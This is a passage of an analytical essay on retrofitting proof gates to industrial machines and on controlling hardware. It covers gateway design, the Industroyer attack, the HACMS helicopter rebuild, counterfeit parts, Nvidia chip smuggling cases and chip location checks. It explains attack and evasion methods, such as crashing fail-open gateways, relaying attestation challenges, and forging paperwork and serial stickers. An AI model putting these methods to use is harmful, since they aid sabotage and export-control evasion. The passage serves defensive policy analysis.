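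A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca explains why officials started so early. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years that migration takes, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. If files must stay secret for 20 years and migration takes ten, z has to be at least 30. Gates on machines protect future actions rather than old secrets, so x drops out. The condition is then that y is less than z, where y is the time needed to retire dangerous legacy devices and z is the time until an adversary can exploit them on a large scale.

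Estimates of z can fall suddenly. If researchers announced a much better attack tomorrow, organizations might spend more on the switch, but their old equipment would be no easier to replace.

Software has moved to post-quantum cryptography much faster than hardware. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, a company that handles a large part of the internet's traffic, used post-quantum key exchange. A few browser makers and network operators had made most of this change through automatic updates. A device whose signature check is fixed in read-only memory can't take such an update and has to be replaced. Gates may be devices of this kind, because secure hardware relies on cryptographic keys. If researchers broke the cryptography in the first generation of gates, regulators might have to replace hardware they had just installed.

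### Whether AI would shorten the wait

The proponents expect AI to do much of this work. Goldhaber and Omohundro give the example of an industrial control system that takes a software team a year to design, build and test. In 2024 they thought that within two years an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon. In their hopeful scenario, companies give an AI their existing code and documents and get back proven replacements, while chipmakers use it to design secure chips for every function. The scenario starts in 2025, which was too early, but the expectation that AI will do much of the design work looks much more reasonable now than it did then.

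They also argue that societies usually act only after a disaster, so it makes sense to have plans ready. The railroads illustrate both the argument and its limits. Congress passed the law about a month after the Los Angeles collision, but installing the equipment took another twelve years.

Adding a design period of D years to the model shows how much AI could help. The time from the law to a legacy share of f becomes

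D + L ln(1/f).

With D = 5, L = 15 and f = 5%, the total is 50 years. If AI reduced D to zero, it would still be 45. But if the law also forced owners to retire old machines ten years after the new ones became available, AI would cut the wait by a third, from 15 years to ten. The reply is therefore much stronger for a regime with compulsory retirement than for one that waits for machines to wear out.

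AI could plausibly have shortened several of the delays in these histories. The railroads had to debug new components and make different systems work together, and shops waited months for someone to test unusual combinations of hardware and software. Better design tools might also have let more suppliers enter the market.

Manufacturing is less flexible, since a chip typically spends two to four months in the factory even when the design is perfect. The number of chips may not be the main obstacle, though, because manufacturers already ship tens of billions of microcontrollers a year, at least comparable to the number of connected devices in the world.

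Installation looks harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a country must replace a million industrial controllers and each takes two technicians two days, including tests. That is four million working days, or about 18,000 technician-years, which would take 3,000 qualified technicians about six years. Capable robots might eventually relieve the shortage, but somebody would first have to build them, and plant owners would have to trust them.

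Many plants also have to stop during the work. A refinery may shut down for major maintenance only once every four or five years, and its owner will want to wait for the next shutdown even if the new controllers are free. AI could speed this up indirectly if it made new machines so much better that owners wanted to replace the old ones early. That already happens with AI chips, but it is less likely with a valve controller that has worked well for 20 years.

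This evidence supports Goldhaber and Omohundro's concession that hardware is a much larger project than software. It also fits Omohundro's warning of great hardship, because the methods that worked fastest cut off people who weren't ready. Television viewers who weren't ready got a blank screen. A water utility that missed its deadline would have to stop pumping, so a government would probably grant it an extension, as Congress did for the railroads.

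Two proponents, Goldhaber and Omohundro, cite a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that superhuman AI will probably arrive in 2028 or 2029, which Omohundro considers technologically plausible. If a law passed in January 2027 and the replacement moved as fast as the switch to digital television did after 2006, it would finish in the spring of 2030, after the forecast dates. At the pace of ADS-B it would finish in 2036, and at the pace of positive train control in early 2039.

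## Fitting gates to old equipment

Owners could avoid much of this wait by adding gates to the machines they already have. The usual method is a bump-in-the-wire gateway, a small box on the cable between a network and an old controller. It checks each command and forwards the acceptable ones unchanged, so the controller needs no new software.

Fitting gateways instead of replacing controllers could save a lot of labor. In the earlier example, 3,000 technicians needed about six years to replace a million controllers. If two technicians could fit and test a gateway in half a day, the same workforce would finish in about a year and a half. But somebody also has to write safety rules for each plant, which may well take longer than the wiring.

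### One command through a gateway

Suppose a town gets its electricity through two parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts. The town uses 120 megawatts, so each line carries 60. Each line has a circuit breaker, a large switch that can disconnect it. A computer in the control room sends a command to open the breaker on line A.

The gateway first parses the message to identify which bytes give the address, the operation and the value, and drops anything that departs from the expected format. Attackers often take over computers by sending malformed input that the parser handles badly, so a gateway with a flawed parser could be taken over too. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from DARPA, the US military's research agency, estimates that roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in a standard public list relate to parsing.

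Next the gateway authenticates the sender, because Modbus and many other old protocols don't. Newer protocols do, but *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial systems, found that plants have adopted them unevenly. Owners therefore usually install gateways in pairs. The gateway at the control room adds a time stamp and a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The gateway at the breaker computes the code again with its own copy of the key, and drops the message if the codes differ or the time stamp is old.

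Finally, the gateway checks the command against its rules and the current state of the plant. "Open" is an allowed value, and the control room is allowed to send it. But opening the breaker would push all 120 megawatts onto line B, so the gateway drops the command and raises an alarm. At night, when the town uses 80 megawatts, the gateway would remove the code and forward the same command.

A simpler gateway might filter only by message type, for example by letting outsiders read measurements but not change anything. It would have to allow either every command to open the breaker or none of them. Filtering by value works well for a boiler, because the gateway can reject any temperature setting above a limit, but a breaker command has only two values and both are normal. To protect the town, the gateway has to predict the command's physical effect.

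Prediction depends on measurements, which often come from old sensors. Someone who forges the readings can make 120 megawatts look like 80, and *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) notes that most older systems have little defense against this. Gateways also have to coordinate. At night the town can do without either line, but not both. If each breaker has its own gateway and commands to disconnect both lines arrive at the same moment, each gateway may approve its own command because the other line is still connected.

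Larger grids need more calculation, but the computer that sends the command could do most of it. It would send the predicted flow on every line, and the gateway would only confirm that the numbers satisfy the grid's equations and stay within the limits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, also describes an easier proof. The gate has to show only that a simple backup controller could still return the plant to a safe state after the next step or two, not that the plant will stay safe indefinitely. The post describes electrical grids as a good fit for such methods because people understand the physics well.

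### Why Industroyer's commands looked normal

On December 17, 2016, a cyberattack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. ESET's *Industroyer* (2017) identifies malware of that name as the main suspect. CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), a US government alert that uses another name for the malware, reports that it could send valid commands directly to substation equipment. According to IT-Online's *Malware threatens industrial controls* (2017), the malware used protocols common in power and transport systems worldwide.

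The malware could open a breaker with correctly formatted messages. Breakers have to open on command because engineers disconnect lines for repairs and during faults. A command that blacks out a neighborhood can be byte-for-byte identical to one an engineer sends before routine maintenance, so a gateway can't tell them apart by checking the format. Checking each command's effect may not be enough either, since CISA also describes rapid repeated switching, in which each command might be acceptable on its own. To prevent that, a gateway would need a record of recent commands and a limit on how often a breaker may move.

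CISA advised operators to make field devices authenticate commands. Where old hardware can't do this, it suggested replacing the hardware or adding a firewall that inspects and authenticates commands on its behalf. That would stop commands from an unauthorized computer on the plant's network. *F-Pro* (Esiner, Mashima and colleagues, 2019) describes a gateway that also verifies the route a message has taken, and argues that such checks could block commands of the kind used in Kyiv. But if attackers control the computer that normally sends the commands, their messages will carry the right code and take the right route. The gateway can then stop them only with a rule about physical effects.

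Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. The attempt failed, but it suggests they wanted to do more than cause an hour-long blackout. A gateway in front of the relays could probably have blocked the attackers' traffic, which served no normal purpose.

### Delay, cost and failure

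Electrical equipment leaves little time for checking messages. Esiner and colleagues list the usual delivery limits as up to 100 milliseconds for commands from a control room, 2 to 10 milliseconds for status updates inside a substation, and less than 2 milliseconds for messages from protective equipment to switches.

Gates are difficult to fit to equipment that uses old serial cables because the cables are slow. At 9,600 baud, a common speed, one byte takes about a millisecond. Tsang and Smith (2008), in *YASIR*, calculate that a pair of gateways that each wait for a complete 20-byte message add 40 milliseconds. Their design avoids most of the waiting. The receiving box passes bytes on as they arrive, and if the authentication code is wrong, the box corrupts the checksum at the end of the message. The old controller then discards the message, as it would after any transmission error.

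| Design | Connection | Added delay | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of boxes that hold whole messages | Serial, 9,600 baud | 40 ms for 20 bytes, 500 ms for 250 bytes | Delay grows with the message |
| American Gas Association's fastest authenticated mode | Serial | 32 byte times, or about 33 ms at 9,600 baud | At least one forged message in 65,536 gets through |
| Tsang and Smith | Serial | At most 18 byte times, or about 19 ms at 9,600 baud | Protocol must have a checksum or length field |
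| Esiner and colleagues | Ethernet | Under 2 ms over one or two hops | Devices must share secret keys in advance |

Some substation messages have to arrive within 10 milliseconds. Tsang and Smith's added delay is too long for them at 9,600 baud, but a line that slow couldn't deliver them in time even without a gateway, because a 20-byte message takes about 21 milliseconds to send. At 115,200 baud, the message and the added delay together take just over 3 milliseconds.

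Mathematical proofs would add to the traffic. Sending a 1,000-byte proof at 9,600 baud takes about a second. A proof gate on a slow line would therefore need very short proofs, or a rule simple enough for the gateway to check without a proof.

On faster networks, the processor is the main constraint. Esiner and colleagues used a low-cost computer board and avoided public-key signatures, which were too slow. Authentication could still use up much of the 2 milliseconds allowed for protective messages, leaving little time to predict physical effects. An engineer could leave those messages ungated and gate only the commands from the control room, but malware inside the substation could then imitate a protective device.

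Other industries can tolerate more delay. According to the Department of Energy's *SSCP Test Results*, a water system may request data only every 10 to 15 minutes, whereas electrical systems often do so every 2 to 4 seconds. The same tests found that building security into the end devices adds much less delay than using a pair of separate boxes. However, many old devices lack the computing power for cryptography, so their owners need the boxes.

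Researchers have recently looked for ways to authenticate messages without making them longer. *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme* (2026) studies a method that replaces the last bits of each number with an authentication code, which reduces control performance somewhat. If four bits of a 16-bit measurement are used for the code, for example, the measurement can distinguish 4,096 levels instead of 65,536. An attacker would also have a one in 16 chance of guessing the four bits each time, so the receiver would have to combine the bits from many messages before trusting them.

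Designers also have to decide what happens when a gateway breaks. If it fails open, commands pass unchecked, so an attacker can get past the gate by crashing it. If it fails shut, operators lose remote control, possibly during an emergency. Failing shut makes sense for a DNA synthesizer, since a late order rarely hurts anyone, but it could be disastrous for a breaker that has to open to prevent a fire. Breakdowns would be routine in a large program. If a country had 10,000 gateways and each failed once in 50 years on average, about 200 would fail every year.

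### Rebuilding a helicopter's software

Some machines have enough computing power for engineers to secure their internal software instead of adding a box. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program did this with the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the original version. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). The break-in took less than an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

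The helicopter has a flight computer that controls the aircraft and a mission computer that handles the ground link and the camera. Engineers first moved the mission computer's software, unchanged, into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could seal off from everything else. The virtual machine ran on seL4, a formally verified kernel (the core of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code. This step let them divide the software into separate compartments, though it added no security by itself. They then rewrote the most sensitive parts, including the cryptography and the ground link, in a language that prevents many common bugs. They left the camera software in its own compartment and assumed it still had security holes.

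On the flight computer, they rewrote part of the control software but kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. They accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world, much as a gateway would. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, calls the method a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening old buildings against earthquakes.

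The main proofs show that seL4's code matches its specification, and that a program in one compartment can't alter another's data or gain extra permissions unless the system's policy allows it. They also rule out unauthorized flows of information, but don't cover leaks through timing. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody proved the whole helicopter secure. The last steps of the argument, from the kernel to the aircraft, were informal.

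The red team then had six weeks to attack the new version, with access to the source code and design documents, and found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts. The researchers then gave the red team full control of the camera compartment, and it still couldn't get out of it. In February 2017 they tested the helicopter in flight with people on board. The test included two attacks, one by malicious camera software meant to change the route and one by a virus from an infected USB stick meant to spread through the mission computer. The helicopter completed its flight safely.

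This is strong evidence that engineers can secure an existing machine without rebuilding all of it. Some descriptions exaggerate the result slightly. The post defending guaranteed safe AI says HACMS established that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs, but the red team's final report says that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack".

HACMS also had a more limited goal than a proof gate. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorized user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to give it. They saw no straightforward defense against an attacker who takes over an authorized user's identity. The rebuilt helicopter would still fly into a stadium if its operator told it to. A proof gate would also need a safety rule. seL4 would be a good place to run the checker because other software couldn't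 tamper with it.

Later projects have moved in this direction. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes tools that generate high-assurance components from specifications and isolate legacy code in virtual machines. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) considers software that checks a drone's commands during flight and describes an attack that threatens both this method and the HACMS approach when either is used alone.

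Klein and colleagues put the work on the kernel at 2 person-years for the design and code and 18 for the proofs, but engineers can reuse the result. A new system that fits the method needs only person-weeks of proof work, plus time to rewrite its software. On the program's small quadcopter, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, which suggests that a manufacturer doesn't need a large staff of proof specialists.

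The method is less promising for old industrial controllers. Engineers need the source code, which the owner of a 25-year-old controller probably doesn't have. seL4 also needs a processor that can keep programs' memory separate, and many small controllers don't have one. For most of these machines, an external gateway is the only practical retrofit.

### Refusing service to uncertified devices

Some owners won't install a gateway voluntarily. Network operators could pressure them by refusing to connect any device that can't show it has a gate. Many office networks already use a mild version of this, admitting only computers with a valid digital certificate. A device with secure hardware could also sign a statement about the software it is running.

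Mobile operators have already excluded old devices nationwide. When Australian operators closed their 3G networks in late 2024, the rules required them to block phones that couldn't make emergency calls over 4G, even if those phones could still make ordinary calls. The blocked phones became much less useful, as analog televisions did after the switch to digital broadcasting.

Blocking other uncertified machines is harder because a network operator can directly check only the device that connects to its network. An uncertified machine can share the connection of a certified router or phone, and the operator may not be able to detect it. A rule that covered every device would also cut off billions of harmless gadgets. A narrower rule for pumps and valves would require the operator to recognize their traffic, which their owners could disguise.

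Plant owners know what equipment they have and can do more to protect it themselves. In May 2025, US agencies advised them to take industrial equipment off the public internet, separate it from office networks and keep the ability to run it by hand. These steps require no new hardware in the controllers and remove many of the easiest targets.

### Controls that no gateway covers

Manual operation helped the water utility in Aliquippa keep the water flowing, but it also bypasses a gateway. A controller's front-panel buttons don't send their signals through the network cable, some switches are wired directly to the motor, and a hand wheel opens a valve without any electronics. Anyone who can reach the cabinet can also plug a laptop into the controller behind the gateway, or persuade an operator to do it. The gateway is still worth having because an intruder on another continent can't do this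 without help.

Radio links need a different design. A drone receives commands through its own antenna, so a box on the ground can't intercept a command from someone else's transmitter. The gate would have to go inside the drone, between the receiver and the flight controller, and even then it couldn't prevent jamming. An older DNA synthesizer may never have had a network connection, in which case the operator loads the sequence on the machine itself.

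How well a retrofit works also depends a lot on who owns the machine. A water utility wants its gateway to work because the gateway protects it from intruders, but someone who buys an old drone or synthesizer to hurt people can remove the gateway. Retrofits are therefore useful mainly against attackers who need to take over other people's equipment.

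## Counterfeit, relabelled and smuggled hardware

Building the gate into new machines avoids most of the trouble with retrofits, but somebody then has to make sure that hardware sold as certified contains a working gate. Armies and hospitals have a similar problem with ordinary electronics, and they often end up with the wrong parts even though they want genuine ones.

### What a buyer or inspector may find

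Irregular hardware comes in four kinds. A fake part is an imitation that carries another company's name. A used part sold as new is genuine but worn, often with a false date or model number. A gray-market part is genuine and may be unused, but was sold outside the channels the maker or the law allows. A falsely certified device may carry its real maker's name, with only the claim that it contains a gate being untrue.

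| Kind | Where it usually enters | When it matters to a certified-hardware mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake part | Independent distributors and online markets | If it replaces the gate or opens a path around it |
| Used part sold as new | Recyclers, then independent distributors | If it predates the mandate and so has no gate |
| Gray-market part | Resellers and shippers, after a legal first sale | If the rules depend on who owns it or where it is |
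| Falsely certified device | The factory, the test laboratory or the border | Always |

A fake capacitor makes a gated drone less reliable but leaves the gate in place. A false certificate is much worse because it makes an ungated machine look legal.

Gray-market chips are less of a problem for proof gates than for export controls. An AI chip smuggled into China today can run anything its new owner wants, whereas a gated chip would still require proofs there. The owner could spend years trying to break the gate in private, but that would be an attack on the gate itself rather than a way around it.

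It also matters whether the buyer is a victim or an accomplice. A hospital that has unknowingly bought a fake will cooperate with any test that might reveal it. Someone who wants an ungated machine needs the false certificate only to satisfy other people, such as customs officers. Most of the evidence on counterfeits concerns victims, so it is a better guide to how well honest buyers can protect themselves than to how easily a criminal could get an ungated machine.

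### Fakes in military equipment

In 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked large defense contractors and some of their testing companies which suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. They reported 1,800 cases covering about a million parts, according to the hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). Investigators traced about 100 of these cases through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. The committee's definition of counterfeits included used parts sold as new. Workers took many of these from electronic waste, sanded off the markings and printed new ones.

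One of the traced cases involved transistors in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter. A company in Shenzhen sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a Californian firm, which sold them to a broadcasting company in Massachusetts. The broadcaster sent them to a recycler as part of 72 pounds of scrapped surplus stock. They seemed to be in their original packaging, so the recycler sold them as new to a Texas subcontractor that supplied Raytheon. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the committee's investigation. A check on its direct supplier would have found an ordinary American company.

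A single Shenzhen company sold about 84,000 suspect parts into the defense supply chain, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012). Stars and Stripes (2012) reported that the Senate committee blamed the industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors. Contractors use these distributors partly because weapons stay in service long after the original manufacturers stop making their parts. Industrial controllers also outlast the production of their parts, so a program that keeps old plants running with certified spares would probably attract counterfeits too.

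The committee's figures don't give the share of parts that are fake, because the committee asked selected companies what they had noticed. The GAO's undercover purchases don't give it either, since the GAO chose among the cheapest offers and warned against generalizing from so few purchases. For *DOD Supply Chain* (GAO, 2012), investigators invented a company, joined two online trading platforms and ordered 16 military-grade parts. Twelve orders used real part numbers, some with dates later than the last production run, and a laboratory judged all 12 deliveries suspect. The other four used part numbers that didn't exist, and vendors supplied those too. The purchases show that some sellers will put whatever label a customer requests on a chip.

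The laboratory needed several kinds of test to catch the fakes. All seven of the obsolete or rare parts passed a solderability test, and most had the right dimensions. More recent data also suggest that a quick test isn't enough. ERAI, a company that collects reports of bad electronic parts, found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits reported in 2025 had passed electrical testing and 12% had failed it, so two-thirds of those with a reported electrical result had passed. Akhoundov notes in *2025 Annual Report* that the true proportion is probably higher because companies often leave out tests that a part passed.

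ERAI's yearly totals are small and fairly flat. It recorded 768 parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024, the most since 2015 according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, and fell to 748 in 2025. Most of that rise and fall came from one batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May 2024. An older Commerce Department survey found far more, with incidents growing from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two series count different things, and both depend on people choosing to report. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* found that the Pentagon wasn't checking whether its agencies reported suspect parts as required, so official counts may be too low.

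### Old Cisco equipment that passed as new

The case of Onur Aksoy is closer to a false certificate, because counterfeiters got around checks that Cisco had built into its network equipment. Aksoy's companies imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong, most of them older Cisco models altered to look like newer, more expensive ones. According to the US Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), the counterfeiters often added components that bypassed Cisco's license check and hardware authentication. The devices reached hospitals, schools and classified military systems.

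Customs officers seized about 180 shipments to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent seven letters demanding that the sales stop. Aksoy answered at least two of the letters with forged documents and often reordered from the supplier whose goods customs had just seized. The business took in more than $100 million. So the authorities knew about the trade for years without ending it, probably because each seized shipment cost Aksoy little.

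In 2020 the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches and found added circuits that exploited a weakness in the switches' check on their startup software. The owner had discovered the switches were fake only when a software update stopped them working. Owners of machines whose proof gates have a similar weakness could also believe they comply.

### How a chip proves its identity

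A cryptographic identity is harder to fake than a label. During manufacture, the chip generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and gives out the public one. The manufacturer signs a certificate, a short file recording that this public key belongs to, say, a model G7 gate with serial number 40312. Anyone who has the manufacturer's own public key can check that signature.

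The certificate alone is weak evidence that a chip is genuine, because anyone can copy a file. To test the chip, an inspector sends it a random number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector checks the answer against the public key in the certificate. A counterfeiter can't rely on replaying old answers. If the challenge is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so a recording of a million answers has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of containing the right one.

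A correct answer proves that something with access to that private key responded just now. It doesn't prove that the key is still in the original chip, since an attacker may have extracted it. If the attacker puts one key into a thousand clones, a central register will show serial number 40312 in use in many places, but a single clone of a scrapped chip would create no duplicate.

A correct answer to a challenge also doesn't show what the chip is attached to. Someone can unsolder a genuine gate from a cheap machine and put it in an ungated synthesizer, where it answers challenges correctly while the motors take commands from elsewhere. To prevent this, designers would have to put the gate and the motor control in the same chip, or give the motors their own keys.

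Finally, the certificate is only as trustworthy as the people who issue it. A factory could make 10,000 gates to order and another 2,000 without the proof checker, then certify them all. Something like this may already happen with simpler parts. Akhoundov mentions a connector maker, Omnetics, that found distributors in China offering more of its product than it had ever made. A register of serial numbers would expose unrecorded gates, but an insider who can sign certificates can probably add entries to the register too.

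### The FTDI affair

Better detection raises the question of what to do with fakes already in use. FTDI, a Scottish company, makes chips that connect simple equipment, such as laboratory instruments and hobbyists' circuit boards, to a computer's USB port. Other firms sold imitations under its name. In the fall of 2014, FTDI released a driver through Windows Update that detected the imitations and set their USB product number to zero. Computers then stopped recognizing the equipment, and switching to a different computer didn't help because the change was stored in the chip.

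Many of the owners had bought finished products and didn't know whose chip was inside. After an outcry, FTDI withdrew the driver within days, and people with some technical skill could restore the number. A 2016 version left the chips intact but replaced the data passing through them with a message that the device wasn't genuine. This was milder for hobbyists, but an industrial machine might respond unpredictably to the message.

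A strict gate regime could do the same thing on a larger scale. If 1% of a country's million industrial controllers turned out to have fake gates, refusing them all would shut down 10,000 controllers, including some in waterworks. The regulator could instead publish the serial numbers and allow a few months for replacement, but the machines would stay ungated until then.

Strict rejection also mainly penalizes owners who don't know that their machine is ungated, because those who know can keep it offline, where no update will reach it.

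### How many AI chips smugglers move

AI accelerators are the most complete current test of whether governments can control hardware. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, the chips are expensive, and few companies make them. Still, *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

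Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from scattered evidence. The Financial Times, using contracts, company filings and interviews, found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range.

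Court cases give a firmer minimum, though most of the charges remain unproven. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China, in a scheme that began around October 2023. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts about $974 million more in four smaller federal cases.

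At $50,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 50,000 chips. If all of them had reached one buyer and each matched an H100, they could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 290 days. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, who may not be able to combine them.

The alleged methods are mostly ordinary commercial fraud. A front company buys the equipment legally, the paperwork names a customer in a country where the export needs no license, and a middleman sends the goods on. In one case described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the supposed buyer was a real-estate company that had never completed a property deal. In another, a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that didn't exist. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes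 similar allegations of false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

The Super Micro indictment also describes how physical inspection can fail. In August 2025 the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were nonworking dummies and that the real servers were already in China. At the usual eight chips per server, that many servers would hold nearly 17,000 accelerators. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others were allegedly recorded moving serial-number stickers from one machine to another.

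A cryptographic challenge would have exposed a dummy at once, provided the inspector connected directly to the machine. These failures are therefore evidence against relying on paperwork and stickers, but they provide little evidence about how well device identity would work.

### Checking where a chip is

A dummy chip in Singapore could fool a remote inspector by forwarding each challenge to the real chip in China and passing back the correct answer. Timing can rule out such a relay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the real chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the answer, but can't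 make it seem closer without extracting the key.

The method is less precise near a border, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond. The regulator would have to treat a long silence as suspicious, or build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new permit.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do it, though he has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is one of three on chip security that senators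 may add to the annual defense bill, whose final text is due this month.

The bill may require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could choose periodic on-site audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because owners can otherwise prepare for them. The alleged sticker swap on the eve of an inspection supports this objection. The text Rehman quotes applies to chips that are exported or transferred, so it apparently would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

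On November 16 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Such companies might qualify for the exception, depending on how the department treats ownership.

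### Bulk shipments and single servers

Defenders of hardware control answer that large-scale diversion is hard to hide because makers can track serial numbers, chips can report their location, and most accelerators go to a handful of buyers. The record so far partly supports them. Investigators found the alleged $2.5 billion scheme, but prosecutors brought charges about two and a half years after it began, and by then many of the chips would have been in use for a long time.

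Whether Nvidia could have noticed sooner is in dispute. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Huang's defense is that the company didn't know, and a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told it. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Republican who chaired Huang's House questioning said he had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling. Automatic location checks would have helped a good deal if Nvidia didn't know, but if it had ignored warnings, somebody else would need to receive the results.

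Small quantities are much harder. Suppose inspectors test a random 1% of all servers with a method that can't be fooled. If smugglers have diverted n servers, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 2,107 servers this is a practical certainty, and for 100 it is 63%. For a single server it is 1%.

Location signals from every chip would work better in principle, since even one missing server would stop sending them. But chips also stop signalling when they break or lose their connection. If one chip in a thousand is silent at any time, a country with a million chips has about 1,000 silent ones to explain, and a stolen eight-chip server adds eight more. Investigators could follow up every long silence, but they may find it hard to disprove an owner's report that a machine was burned or scrapped.

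A single diverted server could run Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, for anyone who wanted to use it for hacking. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China. Each of these servers has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, and Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 when compressed to four bits per parameter. Tracking can make it difficult for a smuggler to assemble a secret training cluster, but it can't reliably keep a finished model away from a small group.

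Location reporting is even less suited to the chips that control physical machines. Ordinary distributors sell so many microcontrollers, often for a dollar or two each, that no one could investigate every one that stops reporting its location. Someone building an ungated synthesizer would need only a few of them.

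## Ordinary chip factories outside the rules

Even a few ungated control chips have to be made in a factory, so a regulator could try to control the factories instead of tracking each chip after its sale. That looks feasible for the most advanced chips, because every leading plant depends on machines from one Dutch company. But the chips that run valves, motors and laboratory machines mostly come from older plants, which are far more numerous and don't need those machines.

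### One supplier of the finest light

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. If λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus, one exposure can't print evenly spaced lines narrower than

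0.25 × λ / NA.

Ordinary deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers. With an NA of 0.93, their limit is about 52 nanometers. Immersion DUV machines put a thin layer of water under the lens, which raises the NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nanometers. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers and can print lines about 10 nanometers wide, even with an NA of 0.33.

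The names of chip generations no longer match these sizes. The narrowest wires on a "28-nanometer" chip are about 45 nanometers wide, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. This is one reason 28 nanometers is a natural boundary for mature nodes, the older processes that still produce most control chips. Finer chips require either EUV or multipatterning, which exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns.

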